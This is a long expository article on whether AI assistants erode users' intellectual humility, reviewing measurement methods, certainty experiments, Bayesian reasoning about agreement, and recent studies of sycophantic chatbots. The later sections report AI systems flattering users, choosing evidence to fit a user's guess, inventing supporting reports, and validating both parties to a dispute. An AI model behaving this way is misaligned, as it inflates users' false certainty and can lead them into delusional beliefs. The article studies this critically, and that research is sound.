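Suppose a list has 20 real scientific terms and 10 invented ones. In January, a user claims to know 12 of the real terms and 1 of the invented ones. In July, with a new list, she claims to know 15 and 4. Learning some science could explain the three extra real terms, but it cannot explain the increase from 10% to 40% on the invented ones.

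The test could detect whether people become confident about subjects on which they previously had no view, a change that the questionnaires largely miss. Someone who has read hundreds of fluent explanations may feel that she has heard of almost everything. Researchers would need to invent new terms for each test, since people would recognise the old ones, and stop participants from looking terms up.

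However, Alfano and colleagues found that overclaiming correlates only weakly with open-mindedness, which suggests that it is only loosely related to humility. The test also doesn't measure how someone treats a belief she has good reason to hold, or whether she would give it up if the evidence changed.

### Calibration tasks

In a calibration task, people answer factual questions and state how likely they think each answer is to be right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how AI affects people's judgement of their own performance, gives the standard: when well-calibrated people report 70% confidence across a set of answers, about 70% of those answers are correct. The simplest score is overconfidence:

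overconfidence = average confidence − percentage correct

A user could answer 20 questions before he starts using an assistant and 20 equally difficult ones six months later, both times without help.

| | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 12 of 20 (60%) | 20 points |
| After six months | 85% | 15 of 20 (75%) | 10 points |

He has learned a good deal, and his accuracy has risen by more than his confidence, so his overconfidence has halved. But because his confidence has risen by five points, a researcher who measured only certainty might conclude that AI had made him less humble. The opposite mistake is also possible. If he had ended with 75% confidence and 45% correct, he would be less confident than at the start but 30 points overconfident.

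The comparison depends on the two sets of questions being equally hard. If the second set were easier, the user could get more answers right without having learned anything. A randomly assigned comparison group helps because it answers the same questions, so any difference in difficulty affects both groups.

Average overconfidence also doesn't show whether people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Suppose two people each get 15 of 20 questions right and have an average confidence of 75%, so neither is overconfident on average. The first says 75% for every answer. The second says 90% for each of her 15 right answers and 30% for each of her 5 wrong ones, so only she knows which answers to check. Researchers should therefore also report how much more confident people are when they are right than when they are wrong. This difference is zero for the first person and 60 percentage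 points for the second.

Whether participants have an AI during the test greatly affects what the test measures. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* summarises research by Fernandes and colleagues in which people using AI performed about three points better but overestimated their performance by about four points, a wider gap than without AI. Those results are for people working with an AI. To find out whether months of use have changed people, researchers would have to test them again without the AI.

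Calibration is only part of humility, and measuring it requires questions with known answers. If a user has spent months discussing his divorce with a chatbot, a geography quiz may not show whether those conversations affected his humility.

### Coding what people write

Researchers can also score the humility or arrogance people show in their writing. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored Reddit posts this way. They adapted a codebook, which lists and defines signs of humility and arrogance, from earlier work on religious discussions and added signs specific to politics, such as tribal language and inflated claims of expertise.

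Three annotators went through the first 50 posts together to agree on what the signs meant. They then worked independently in rounds, discussing disagreements and revising the definitions after each round. A post counted as humble if it had more signs of humility than of arrogance, arrogant if it had more signs of arrogance, and neutral if it had neither.

Even trained annotators found it hard to label the posts consistently. After the team had dropped the rarest signs, agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was still only 0.63, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators then reviewed every post again and agreed on the labels. The final set had 359 posts, and the coding took at least 40 hours.

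A study with thousands of users would need to automate this work. D'Alonzo and colleagues gave the codebook to the language model GPT-4.1 and compared its labels with the annotators'. Its F1 score, which combines how many posts of each kind the model finds with how often its labels are right, was 0.74 out of 1. Its main error was labelling too many posts neutral, including about 40% of the humble posts and about 40% of the arrogant ones.

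If a model mislabels humble and arrogant posts as neutral equally often in both groups, the difference between the groups looks smaller than it is. Suppose researchers score humble posts as 1, neutral ones as 0 and arrogant ones as −1, and the true average is 0.20 in a comparison group and 0.10 among AI users. If the model labels 40% of the humble posts and 40% of the arrogant posts as neutral in both groups, and makes no other errors, the measured averages will be 0.12 and 0.06. The measured erosion is then 0.06 instead of 0.10. Its direction is still correct, but the researchers would need more participants to detect it.

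The errors are a more serious problem if they differ between the groups. Regular users may let an assistant polish their posts or pick up phrases such as "I could be wrong, but" from its replies. The model might then score them as humbler when only their style has changed. To avoid this, researchers could ask everyone to write a short text without AI, though people may write differently for researchers than they do on their own.

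Researchers can also code the messages that people send to an assistant, which requires no extra data collection. *Chrysalis* (Arun, Vader and colleagues, 2025) had 36 computer science students each hold two conversations with GPT-4o, lasting at least 25 minutes each. In one, the student taught a topic to an AI playing an ignorant learner, and in the other, an AI tutor taught the student. GPT-4o then marked each of the students' messages as showing humility or not. On average, it marked 24% of a student's messages as showing humility when the student was learning, and 10% when the student was teaching.

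The students are unlikely to have become humbler between the two conversations. The researchers suggest that expressing uncertainty is more acceptable for a learner than for a teacher. The order may also have contributed, since all the students taught first and learned second. Either way, the same problem could affect studies that track users through their chat logs. Many people might start by asking an assistant to explain things and later mostly give it instructions. Their messages would then contain fewer admissions of ignorance even if their humility hadn't changed.

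Language models can also fail at simpler coding tasks, such as identifying which answers amount to "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues planned to check their own coding of these answers with two recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but both proved unreliable, so the team dropped the idea. Researchers should therefore test a model against human coders on their own material before relying on it.

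### Saying "I don't know" with an AI at hand

Declining to answer a question when one doesn't know the answer is perhaps the most direct behavioural sign of humility. Marcoccia and colleagues made it the main outcome of five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant saw six film questions of the kind described earlier, which the AI nearly always got wrong, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers wanted the advice to be bad because following good advice is sensible, which would have made a drop in "I don't know" answers hard to criticise.

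The team counted blank answers and random typing as "I don't know", but counted a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer. In the first experiment the AI answered live and failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later experiments used recorded answers from the same model. In the first four experiments participants chose whether to see the AI's answer, and in the last it appeared automatically. The last three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. When it was, participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

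| Experiment (participants) | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853), automatic advice | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
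| 4, automatic advice | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The effect is large in every row. People with access to the AI almost stopped declining to answer, whether or not they asked for its answer. They attempted more questions but gave fewer correct answers overall, so the AI must have led some of them to miss questions they would otherwise have got right.

Experiment 2 also asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, which allows a rough check of calibration. Without stakes, average confidence was 29.6 among people without AI, compared with 28% correct answers, and 75.9 among people with AI, compared with 10% correct answers. The comparison is approximate because participants also rated their confidence on questions they declined. People without AI declined only 17% of the time in this experiment, about half as often as in the others, and the researchers suspect that asking about confidence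 encouraged guessing. Confidence and declining are therefore probably best measured on separate questions.

Under the payment rule, answering made sense only if a person had a better than even chance of being right. In experiment 2, people with AI answered 98% of the questions and got 17% right, losing about 6 cents a question. People without AI also guessed more than they should have, but lost only about 1 cent a question.

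Putting money at stake helped a little. People consulted the AI less often (4.9 times out of 6 instead of 5.4 in experiment 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in experiment 3), and those with access to it got more answers right. In experiment 3, people also declined more often, with or without AI. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining, but they did not find this in any of the three experiments. They conclude that AI reduces people's willingness to use their own judgement rather than their capacity to do so. But even with money at stake, people with AI declined far less often than people without it.

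Shaw and Nave (2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for how using an AI may lead people to override their own judgement. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave's experiments secretly varied whether the AI was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated the pattern. Marcoccia and colleagues added a measure of whether people would decline to answer, which the earlier studies lacked.

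Marcoccia and colleagues used only one kind of question in their experiments, and the AI was a weak model, Step 3.5 Flash. When they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest but were often right on the others. Nobody yet knows whether people would decline as rarely with an AI that was usually right, though they would have less reason to.

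It is also unclear how far the results concern humility. Participants did not know which model they were using or that the researchers had chosen questions to make it fail. Someone who thinks "I can't remember the colour of that turtle, but the AI probably knows" is modest about her own memory but trusts the AI too much. Arrogance about one's own knowledge and excessive trust in the AI would both reduce the number of "I don't know" answers, and the experiments cannot separate them. A researcher could do so by asking participants, after each answer, how likely it is to be right and how likely they would have been to get it right alone.

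Above all, the experiments measured how people answered with an AI at hand, not whether AI use had changed them lastingly. To test for erosion, researchers could randomly assign people to months of AI use or to a comparison group, then give everyone new questions with no AI available and compare how often each group declines to answer. They would also need to compare accuracy, because people who have learned more have less reason to say "I don't know."

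## How do experiments raise or lower people's certainty?

Long before AI assistants existed, social psychologists ran experiments that made people more or less sure of their opinions. One method was to tell people that others agreed with them. These experiments show what tends to make people surer, and so what researchers should look for when people talk to an AI. However, a person can grow surer without losing humility, as the traveller did when she checked the timetable.

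### Clarity and correctness

Researchers measure attitude certainty by asking people how certain they are. According to *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (Rucker et al., 2014), certainty has no objective measure. A quiz can test how much someone knows about a topic, but certainty is a person's own judgement of an opinion. Researchers can also look for certainty indirectly. People tend to act on attitudes they are certain of, so Tormala and Petty (2004), in *Source Credibility and Attitude Certainty*, checked how closely people's intentions matched their attitudes.

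Certainty has two parts. Attitude clarity is the sense of knowing what one thinks, and attitude correctness is the sense that what one thinks is right. A father may be clear that he opposes phones in schools and still suspect he is wrong.

Only correctness bears directly on intellectual humility. The father would not become less humble by getting clearer about his own opinion, but he might if he became surer that it was right without learning anything that supported it. Correctness also seems to affect how people treat opponents. *Values and attitude certainty* (Blankenship and colleagues, 2022) cites research linking correctness to a more competitive style in conflicts.

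Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007), in *Unpacking Attitude Certainty*, separated the two parts in four experiments:

- **Experiment 1** used factor analysis, a method for finding which answers rise and fall together. Answers about clarity and answers about correctness behaved as measures of two different things.
- **Experiment 2** had some participants express the same attitude repeatedly. They became clearer about it, but no surer that it was correct.
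- **Experiment 3** told participants how many people agreed with them. Those who heard that many did were surer that they were correct, but no clearer about what they thought.
- **Experiment 4** tested whether people would resist a message that argued against their attitude. Clarity and correctness each made them harder to persuade.

Tormala and Rucker (2025) describe the consensus feedback in *Attitudes*, a handbook chapter. Undergraduates gave their opinion of a new university policy. The researchers then told some of them that most other students surveyed shared their view, and others that very few did, regardless of what the students had actually said. This design shows that feedback about agreement matters, but comparing the two groups cannot show how much of the difference came from hearing that most people agreed and how much from hearing that very few did, which is an important gap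 for a study of agreeable AI.

Agreement from others can make people surer that their attitude is correct without making them clearer about what that attitude is. Prislin and colleagues (2012) explain in *Populism vs. elitism* that when other people share an attitude, it starts to seem like a reflection of how things really are rather than a personal reaction.

Clarity and correctness are not always easy to separate in practice. Blankenship and colleagues asked 190 undergraduates to read an editorial against civil rights policies and write down their thoughts. Two groups then received a made-up computer score, either 2 or 9 out of 10, for how far their thoughts rested on their important values. A third group got no score. Everyone answered four questions about clarity and three about correctness, on scales from 1 ("not certain at all") to 9 ("very certain").

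| Average rating | No feedback | Weakly based on values | Strongly based on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourability towards civil rights policies | 5.45 | 5.85 | 5.64 |
| Clarity | 5.59 | 5.57 | 6.36 |
| Correctness | 4.92 | 5.18 | 5.57 |

The invented score made students clearer about their attitudes without changing the attitudes themselves. The researchers concluded that it did not affect how correct students thought their attitudes were, because the groups' ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.08). But students given the high score rated their correctness 0.65 points higher than students who got no feedback, nearly as large a difference as the 0.77 points for clarity. A larger study might well have found an effect on both.

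Clarity and correctness were also strongly correlated in this experiment, at about 0.70 (the published figure has a minus sign, probably a misprint). They therefore share about half of their variation, so researchers will need large samples to show that a conversation with an AI changes only one of them.

### Repetition, ease and flattering feedback

Repeating an opinion makes it come to mind faster, and people seem to treat that speed as a sign that they are sure. Tormala and Rucker describe an experiment by Holland and colleagues (2003) in which participants reported their attitudes to two issues either once or six times, using a different scale each time. Those who answered six times retrieved their attitudes more easily and felt more certain of them, even though they had learned nothing new about the issues.

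People's certainty also depends on how easily they can think of reasons for their view. Haddock and colleagues (1999) asked people for either three arguments for their own position on doctor-assisted suicide, which is easy, or seven, which is hard. Among people with initially moderate views, those who produced three arguments ended up more certain than those who produced seven. Tormala and Rucker's explanation is that people consider arguments more valid when they come to mind easily.

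An AI assistant can list seven arguments in seconds, so a user who asks for them never runs out of reasons herself, which might have made her less sure. However, Haddock's participants had to think of the arguments themselves, and people may not draw the same conclusion from how easily a machine produces them.

Researchers have also changed certainty by giving people false feedback about their own thinking. Barden and Petty (2008) had participants list their thoughts about an issue, then told some that they had listed more thoughts than most people and others that they had listed fewer. Those told they had listed more believed they had thought about the issue more carefully and became more certain of their attitudes. An assistant that tells a user "you've clearly thought hard about this" gives much the same feedback. It can do so without endorsing the user's opinion, so a study that counted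 only explicit agreement would miss it.

Approval can also make opinions more extreme, even when it is slight. In an experiment by Insko (1965), research assistants phoned undergraduates to ask whether they agreed with statements about a proposed springtime activity at their university. With some students, the caller said "good" after certain answers. Those students ended up with more extreme attitudes to the activity. The experiment does not show that they also became surer, because it measured only how extreme their attitudes were.

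### Resisting an argument

People can also become surer of an opinion by defending it. In *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger*, Tormala and Petty (2002) asked participants to argue against a message that opposed their opinion. Everyone read the same message, but the researchers told some participants that its arguments were strong and told others that the arguments were weak.

Both groups resisted the message, ending up no closer to its position than a control group that had not read it. But participants who thought they had resisted strong arguments became more certain of their original attitudes, while those who thought the arguments were weak were no more certain than the control group. People seem to reason that an opinion is probably right if it withstands strong arguments.

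Later experiments found limits to this effect. Participants in Tormala and Petty's 2004 study became surer after resisting a message from an expert, but not after resisting one from someone with little expertise. *Resistance to Persuasion and Attitude Certainty* found the effect mainly among people who thought carefully about the message. Rucker and colleagues report that people who find it hard to resist a message can become less certain without changing their minds.

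These findings suggest that an assistant that challenges its users may not always keep them humble. A user who argues with an assistant she considers an expert and remains unpersuaded may become surer of her opinion. Another user may keep her opinion but become less sure of it because she noticed that she had no good reply. A researcher who measured only their opinions would see no change in either user.

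Being persuaded can also make people more certain. In experiments by Rucker and Petty (2004), people who tried and failed to find fault with a message became more certain of their new attitude than people who had not looked for faults. They seem to have concluded that a message with no obvious faults must be right. A user who fails to find the flaw in a persuasive but false AI answer might likewise take that failure as evidence that the answer is true.

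### What makes people less sure

Several of these methods can also lower certainty, as with the seven arguments. Other experiments have lowered it by changing what people know about their evidence. According to Tormala and Rucker, people become less certain when a researcher points out that they lack relevant information, and they are less certain after reading both favourable and unfavourable facts than after reading facts that all point the same way. Rucker and colleagues also cite a study by Koehler (1994) in which people who had to think of several possible answers to a question, such as what a stranger's job might be, were less confident than people who thought of only one.

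An assistant could make a user less certain by mentioning what the user has not told it, giving evidence on both sides, or suggesting another explanation for a friend's silence. But balance does not always reduce certainty. People also become surer when they think someone has considered both the pros and the cons, because their information then seems more complete. A user who asks a neutral assistant about a planned career change and reads a list of advantages and disadvantages might therefore become less sure, because the evidence is mixed, or surer, because she feels she has covered everything. Researchers who use a neutral assistant for their comparison group cannot assume that it leaves users' certainty unchanged.

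### Agreement among people

The consensus experiment used feedback about strangers and a new policy. Studies of friends, group discussions and advisers have mostly had similar results. Both Koriat, Adiv and Schwarz (2016) and Koriat and colleagues (2018) review earlier work and describe agreement as raising people's confidence and disagreement as creating tension and uncertainty.

Who agrees also matters. Priester and Petty (2001), whose work Tormala and Rucker summarise, found that people feel more torn about an issue when someone they like disagrees with them or someone they dislike agrees. An assistant's agreement may therefore affect users more if they have grown fond of it.

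**Like-minded networks.** Visser and Mirabile (2004) used four studies, some experimental and some correlational, to compare people whose social networks shared their views with people whose networks held a range of views. Those in like-minded networks were more resistant to changing their attitudes. There was only tentative evidence that agreement had made them more certain, which would be the most obvious explanation. There was clearer evidence that they felt less ambivalent about the issue.

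An assistant that never raises the drawbacks of a user's opinion might work in the same way. The user may have fewer doubts to weigh, even if she never thinks "the AI agrees with me, so I must be right." Researchers could detect this by measuring ambivalence alongside certainty.

Few other studies have examined this question in people's real networks. Robison and colleagues (2018), who studied how political discussion affects attitude strength, knew of only one nationally representative study on the subject, by Visser and Mirabile. Correlations in real networks are also hard to interpret because people with firm opinions may choose friends who share them.

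In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 Colorado citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, talked with others from their own city. Participants gave their views anonymously before the discussions, according to an article Sunstein wrote for Oxford University Press. After talking, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative.

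The main result is about how extreme participants' opinions became, not how certain they were. It also doesn't show how much of the shift agreement caused. Participants heard new arguments and spent time thinking about the issues, and even thinking about an issue alone can make a person's opinion more extreme. To isolate the effect of agreement, researchers would need comparison groups that spent just as long on the same issues but weren't like-minded. In a study of AI, the neutral assistant provides this comparison.

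The closest human parallel to a sycophantic assistant may be an experiment in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009). Participants estimated the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt and said how confident they were. They then saw estimates from three advisers and could revise their own. They could earn a bonus for accuracy.

*Echo Chamber Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the main results of an experiment in which participants made an estimate, saw three other estimates as advice, and then gave a final estimate. Half the time, participants read that the advice came at random from a pool of 100 estimates, and the other half that it was among those closest to their own first estimate. Selected advice raised their confidence, but random advice did not. Participants could also bet on their final estimates, and they did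 so 58% of the time after selected advice and 42% after random advice.

The confidence people gained from advice close to their own guesses was misplaced. In a 2008 conference abstract, the researchers report that people's final estimates were more accurate after random advice. Suppose a bowl of rice has 200 calories and a participant guesses 320. Three advisers selected for closeness might say 310, 320 and 330, which seems to confirm the guess, but advisers selected the same way would also seem to confirm a guess of 150. Three random advisers might say 170, 230 and 290. Their disagreement makes them look unreliable, but moving towards their average of 230 would bring the participant closer to the truth.

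The participants knew how the advice had reached them, and they still became more confident. Yaniv and colleagues think people notice how closely opinions agree but neglect whether those opinions are independent. If the same is true of AI, an assistant's agreement may make users more certain even when they have been warned that it tends to agree with everyone. This needs testing, because calorie estimates have a right answer, and people may be more wary when a machine praises their politics.

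Yousif and colleagues (2019) found that people failed to distinguish a true consensus, in which several sources support a claim independently, from a false one that repeats a single source. People made this mistake even right after saying that a true consensus was more believable. A person who asks an assistant the same question on five evenings and gets the same answer each time has something like a false consensus, although it may feel like growing support.

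### What certainty does afterwards

Greater certainty would matter less if it only changed how people answered a question about certainty. But it also affects whether they keep an opinion, defend it and act on it. Rucker and colleagues describe three typical findings:

- **Persistence.** The more certain people were of their attitude to a political candidate, the more likely they were to have a similar attitude ten or more days later (Bassili, 1996).
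- **Resistance.** People who were certain of their attitude to a new exam policy were more likely to reject an attempt to change it, in research by Tormala and Petty.
- **Action.** Students' attitudes to taking part in psychology experiments predicted whether they did so better when the students were certain of those attitudes (Fazio and Zanna, 1978).

People who feel certain also tend to process new information less carefully, perhaps because they feel less need for it. Of the consequences of certainty, this is the closest to a loss of humility, and it could make misplaced certainty last. For example, if an assistant makes someone too sure of a medical opinion, they may skim the leaflet that would have corrected it.

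Uncertainty doesn't guarantee open-mindedness, though. In studies by Sawicki and colleagues (2011), which Tormala and Rucker describe, participants chose which information to read about an issue. When the information was unfamiliar, participants who were unsure of their attitudes favoured supporting material more than confident participants did. The unsure participants may have been looking for reassurance. If so, users who are least certain to begin with could be the most likely to seek out an agreeable assistant.

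Certainty can even make people easier to persuade. In *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008) told participants about a new department store. They separately varied how mixed participants' feelings about the store were and how certain participants were of their attitudes. Participants then read a message challenging those attitudes.

Certainty made people with clearly positive or clearly negative feelings harder to persuade, as earlier research had found, but it made people with mixed feelings easier to persuade. The researchers suggest that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already tends to have. For example, someone who is sure that a plan has both serious advantages and serious drawbacks is also sure that the other side has some good arguments.

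A rise in certainty is ambiguous unless the study also measures ambivalence. Suppose a woman discusses moving abroad with an assistant that challenges her thinking, and ends up very certain that the decision is close. Her certainty score has gone up, but she may be more open to argument than before.

### Predictions for AI assistants

People who ask an assistant about one of their opinions usually have to state it, and they often restate it to correct misunderstandings or add details. If this works like repeated expression in the laboratory, it should make them clearer about what they think. An attentive assistant could add to the effect. Blankenship and colleagues cite research in which speakers who were listened to well became clearer about their opinions but no surer that those opinions were correct. Agreement from the assistant should instead make users surer that they are right.

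Most conversations with an agreeable assistant combine the two, so a study that asks only "How certain are you?" could mistake the effect of talking for the effect of agreement. Suppose talking to any assistant raises clarity by 0.8 points on a nine-point scale, and agreement raises correctness by 0.6. With the four clarity questions and three correctness questions that Blankenship and colleagues used, the results would be:

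| Group | Change in clarity | Change in correctness | Change in the average of all seven answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral assistant | +0.8 | 0 | +0.46 |
| Agreeable assistant | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.71 |

Comparing the agreeable assistant with no conversation would show certainty rising by 0.71 points, but nearly two-thirds of that rise would come from users stating their views, which doesn't threaten humility. Comparing the two assistants removes that part and leaves an average difference of about 0.25 points. Looking at correctness separately shows the full effect of agreement, which is 0.6 points.

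The prediction about correctness is less secure than the one about clarity. In the consensus experiment, students heard that many of their peers agreed with them, whereas an assistant is only one source. Users might give its agreement extra weight if they regard it as an expert, because people are more certain of attitudes based on information from experts. They might give it less weight if they believe the assistant would have agreed with anyone. People do sometimes lose certainty when they think an opinion rests on irrelevant or illegitimate grounds, but the calorie experiment suggests that they don't reliably discount agreement that someone has selected for them. Recent experiments have tested the prediction directly by measuring certainty after conversations with AI.

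None of the laboratory work shows what happens over months, and nearly all of it changed people's certainty and measured the result in a single session. Bassili's follow-up after ten days or more tested whether people who were already certain kept their attitudes, not whether an experimental boost to certainty lasted or grew with repetition. Many experiments also used topics on which participants had little reason to hold firm views, such as a campus policy or an unfamiliar shop. Certainty about a marriage or a religion may be much harder to change, or may already be so high that a nine-point scale can barely register an increase.

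## When should agreement make a person more confident?

Agreement tends to make people more confident, and sometimes it should. If two doctors examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis, both have good reason to become more confident. To judge how much of a user's extra confidence is misplaced, researchers need to know how much of an increase the assistant's agreement justified. They can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, as a standard.

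### What agreement is worth

Agreement is evidence that a person is right only if the source would agree more often when the person is right than when the person is wrong. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if right ÷ chance of agreement if wrong)

Suppose a tenant is 60% sure that her landlord must return her deposit, so her odds are 1.5. She asks an adviser at a housing charity, who works out his own answer before hearing hers. He would agree with her 80% of the time if she is right and 30% of the time if she is wrong. His agreement multiplies her odds by 80/30, or about 2.67, which raises them to 4, so she should now be 80% sure. A sycophantic assistant might agree 95% of the time if she is right and 90% of the time if she is wrong. Its agreement multiplies her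 original odds by only 95/90, or about 1.06, so she should be about 61% sure.

| Source | Agrees if she is right | Agrees if she is wrong | Warranted confidence after one agreement | After three agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent adviser | 80% | 30% | 80% | 97% |
| Sycophantic assistant | 95% | 90% | 61% | 64% |

If the tenant mistakes the assistant for a source as good as the adviser, she will be 97% sure after three agreements, when she should be only 64% sure. Out of 1,000 users in her position, about 806 would hear the assistant agree three times and become 97% sure, and about 292 of those 806 would be wrong.

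These users have reasoned correctly from a false belief about the assistant, so their overconfidence doesn't by itself show a lack of humility. It would be different if they had ignored good reasons to think that the assistant agrees with everyone.

The figures for three agreements assume that the answers are independent given the truth, meaning that once we know whether she is right, one agreement doesn't make the next more likely. Repeated answers from one assistant rarely meet this condition, because they come from the same model and often from the same conversation. If the second and third answers just repeat the first, three agreements are no more evidence than one, and the confidence warranted by the sycophant's agreement drops back to 61%.

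Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that a source can sometimes add evidence even if it isn't independent. Suppose the adviser, having agreed once, would agree again 98% of the time if the tenant is right and 90% of the time if she is wrong. His second answer depends heavily on his first, but his agreeing again still raises her warranted confidence from 80% to about 81%.

A sycophantic assistant's disagreement is stronger evidence than its agreement. The assistant would disagree with the tenant 5% of the time if she is right and 10% of the time if she is wrong, so its disagreement should halve her odds of being right and lower her confidence from 60% to 43%. But it would disagree only about 7% of the time.

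An assistant might agree often because its users are often right, so its rate of agreement doesn't show how much confidence its agreement should give them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions, matched the user's stated view on 71.7% of one set of opinion questions, where 50% would be neutral. In a more informative test, they gave the model 1,591 personal conflicts, each told once from either side. In 24.6% of these pairs, it told both narrators that they were not in the wrong. If an assistant would say this to either person, hearing it tells neither of them anything about who was at fault.

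### Examples chosen to fit the user's view

An assistant can also make users too confident through its choice of evidence, without saying that it agrees or telling them anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a user who has seen some initial evidence, d₀, and considers several hypotheses, h, with probabilities p(h | d₀). The user picks a hypothesis, h\*, according to those probabilities and tells the assistant. The assistant then supplies a new example, d₁, and the user updates by Bayes' rule:

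p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

An impartial assistant draws its examples from the world, so over many rounds the user comes to favour the hypothesis that best predicts what happens. A sycophantic assistant draws its examples from p(d | h\*), the distribution expected if the user's hypothesis, h\*, were true. The user doesn't know this and treats the examples as fresh evidence about the world.

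Batista and Griffiths prove that sycophantic examples do not change users' beliefs on average. Individual users, however, become more and more certain. Suppose 100 people each give one explanation of a friend's behaviour a 60% chance and another a 40% chance. About 60 of them suggest the first explanation to the assistant, and 40 suggest the second. If the assistant keeps giving each person examples that fit their suggestion, they each end up almost certain of the explanation they suggested. They have become more certain without learning more as a group.

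To test the model, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of a classic puzzle, in which they had to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The true rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their guess, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sequences, following different instructions for different groups.

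| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a preset list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The default assistant had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Its users became more confident on average, though only about 6% of them found the rule. A fifth group used an assistant instructed to praise their thinking but not told which sequences to show, and 11.8% of them found the rule. That is no worse than the default group, which suggests that the low success rate here came from the choice of examples rather than from a lack or excess of flattery.

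Random sequences helped more than contradictory ones. One reason may be that a sequence chosen to contradict a guess can still suggest another rule that is too narrow. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but fits "goes up in equal steps". The random sequences didn't depend on what the participant had said. An assistant that challenges its users may therefore reduce their confidence without giving them the benefit of an independent source.

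The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting groups was not statistically significant, and the difference between the default and contradicting groups was barely significant. The gap between the default and random groups was far clearer. More people in the random group left before giving a final confidence rating (16%, against 2% in the confirming group), but too few to explain a gap that large. The puzzle was also abstract, and most people finished the study in about five minutes, so the results may not carry over to beliefs they care about.

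### A simulated spiral

In a real conversation, each reply can affect what the user says next. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this feedback to explain reports that people became convinced of outlandish ideas after long exchanges with chatbots. One of them, an accountant named Eugene Torres, started using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

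The simulated user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and starts at 50%. In the simulation they are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states one of the two views, choosing at random in proportion to her current belief.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. In a sycophantic round, it gives whichever report best supports the view she has just stated, even if it has to make one up. In an impartial round, it picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately.
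4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, believing that the chatbot is always impartial.

She therefore multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, after each report of danger. Starting from 50%, she passes 99% certainty once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety. The chatbot does not aim to persuade her of this. But if early reports happen to point to danger, she voices that view more often, hears more reports that support it, and leans further towards it.

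The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how many users reached 99% certainty in the false view. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was sycophantic in every round. Even one sycophantic round in ten raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that made up reports at random, whatever the user had said, misled fewer people than the sycophantic one, so the harm didn't come from falsehoods alone.

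Restricting the chatbot to true reports reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. A true piece of evidence chosen at random suggests that vaccines are dangerous 40% of the time. When the chatbot can choose between two pieces, at least one suggests danger 64% of the time. A user who has just said that vaccines are dangerous will therefore usually hear something true that supports her.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is during the conversation. She was much less likely to spiral than an uninformed user, but a moderately sycophantic chatbot still put her at more risk than an impartial one. When the chatbot could make things up, her risk fell again at high levels of sycophancy because she soon noticed it. A chatbot limited to true reports misled her more often than one that could make things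 up, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect than fabrication.

The informed user's risk is small, however. If she correctly understands how the chatbot works, she must be right at least 99 times out of 100 when she reaches 99% certainty. If she starts at 50%, she will become that certain of a false view in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that with a billion chatbot users, even a very small increase in risk could affect many people. But the result in which half of users spiral requires a user who never suspects the chatbot, and who is an "ideal Bayesian" only in the sense that she calculates perfectly from a false assumption.

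### How far real users resemble the simulated one

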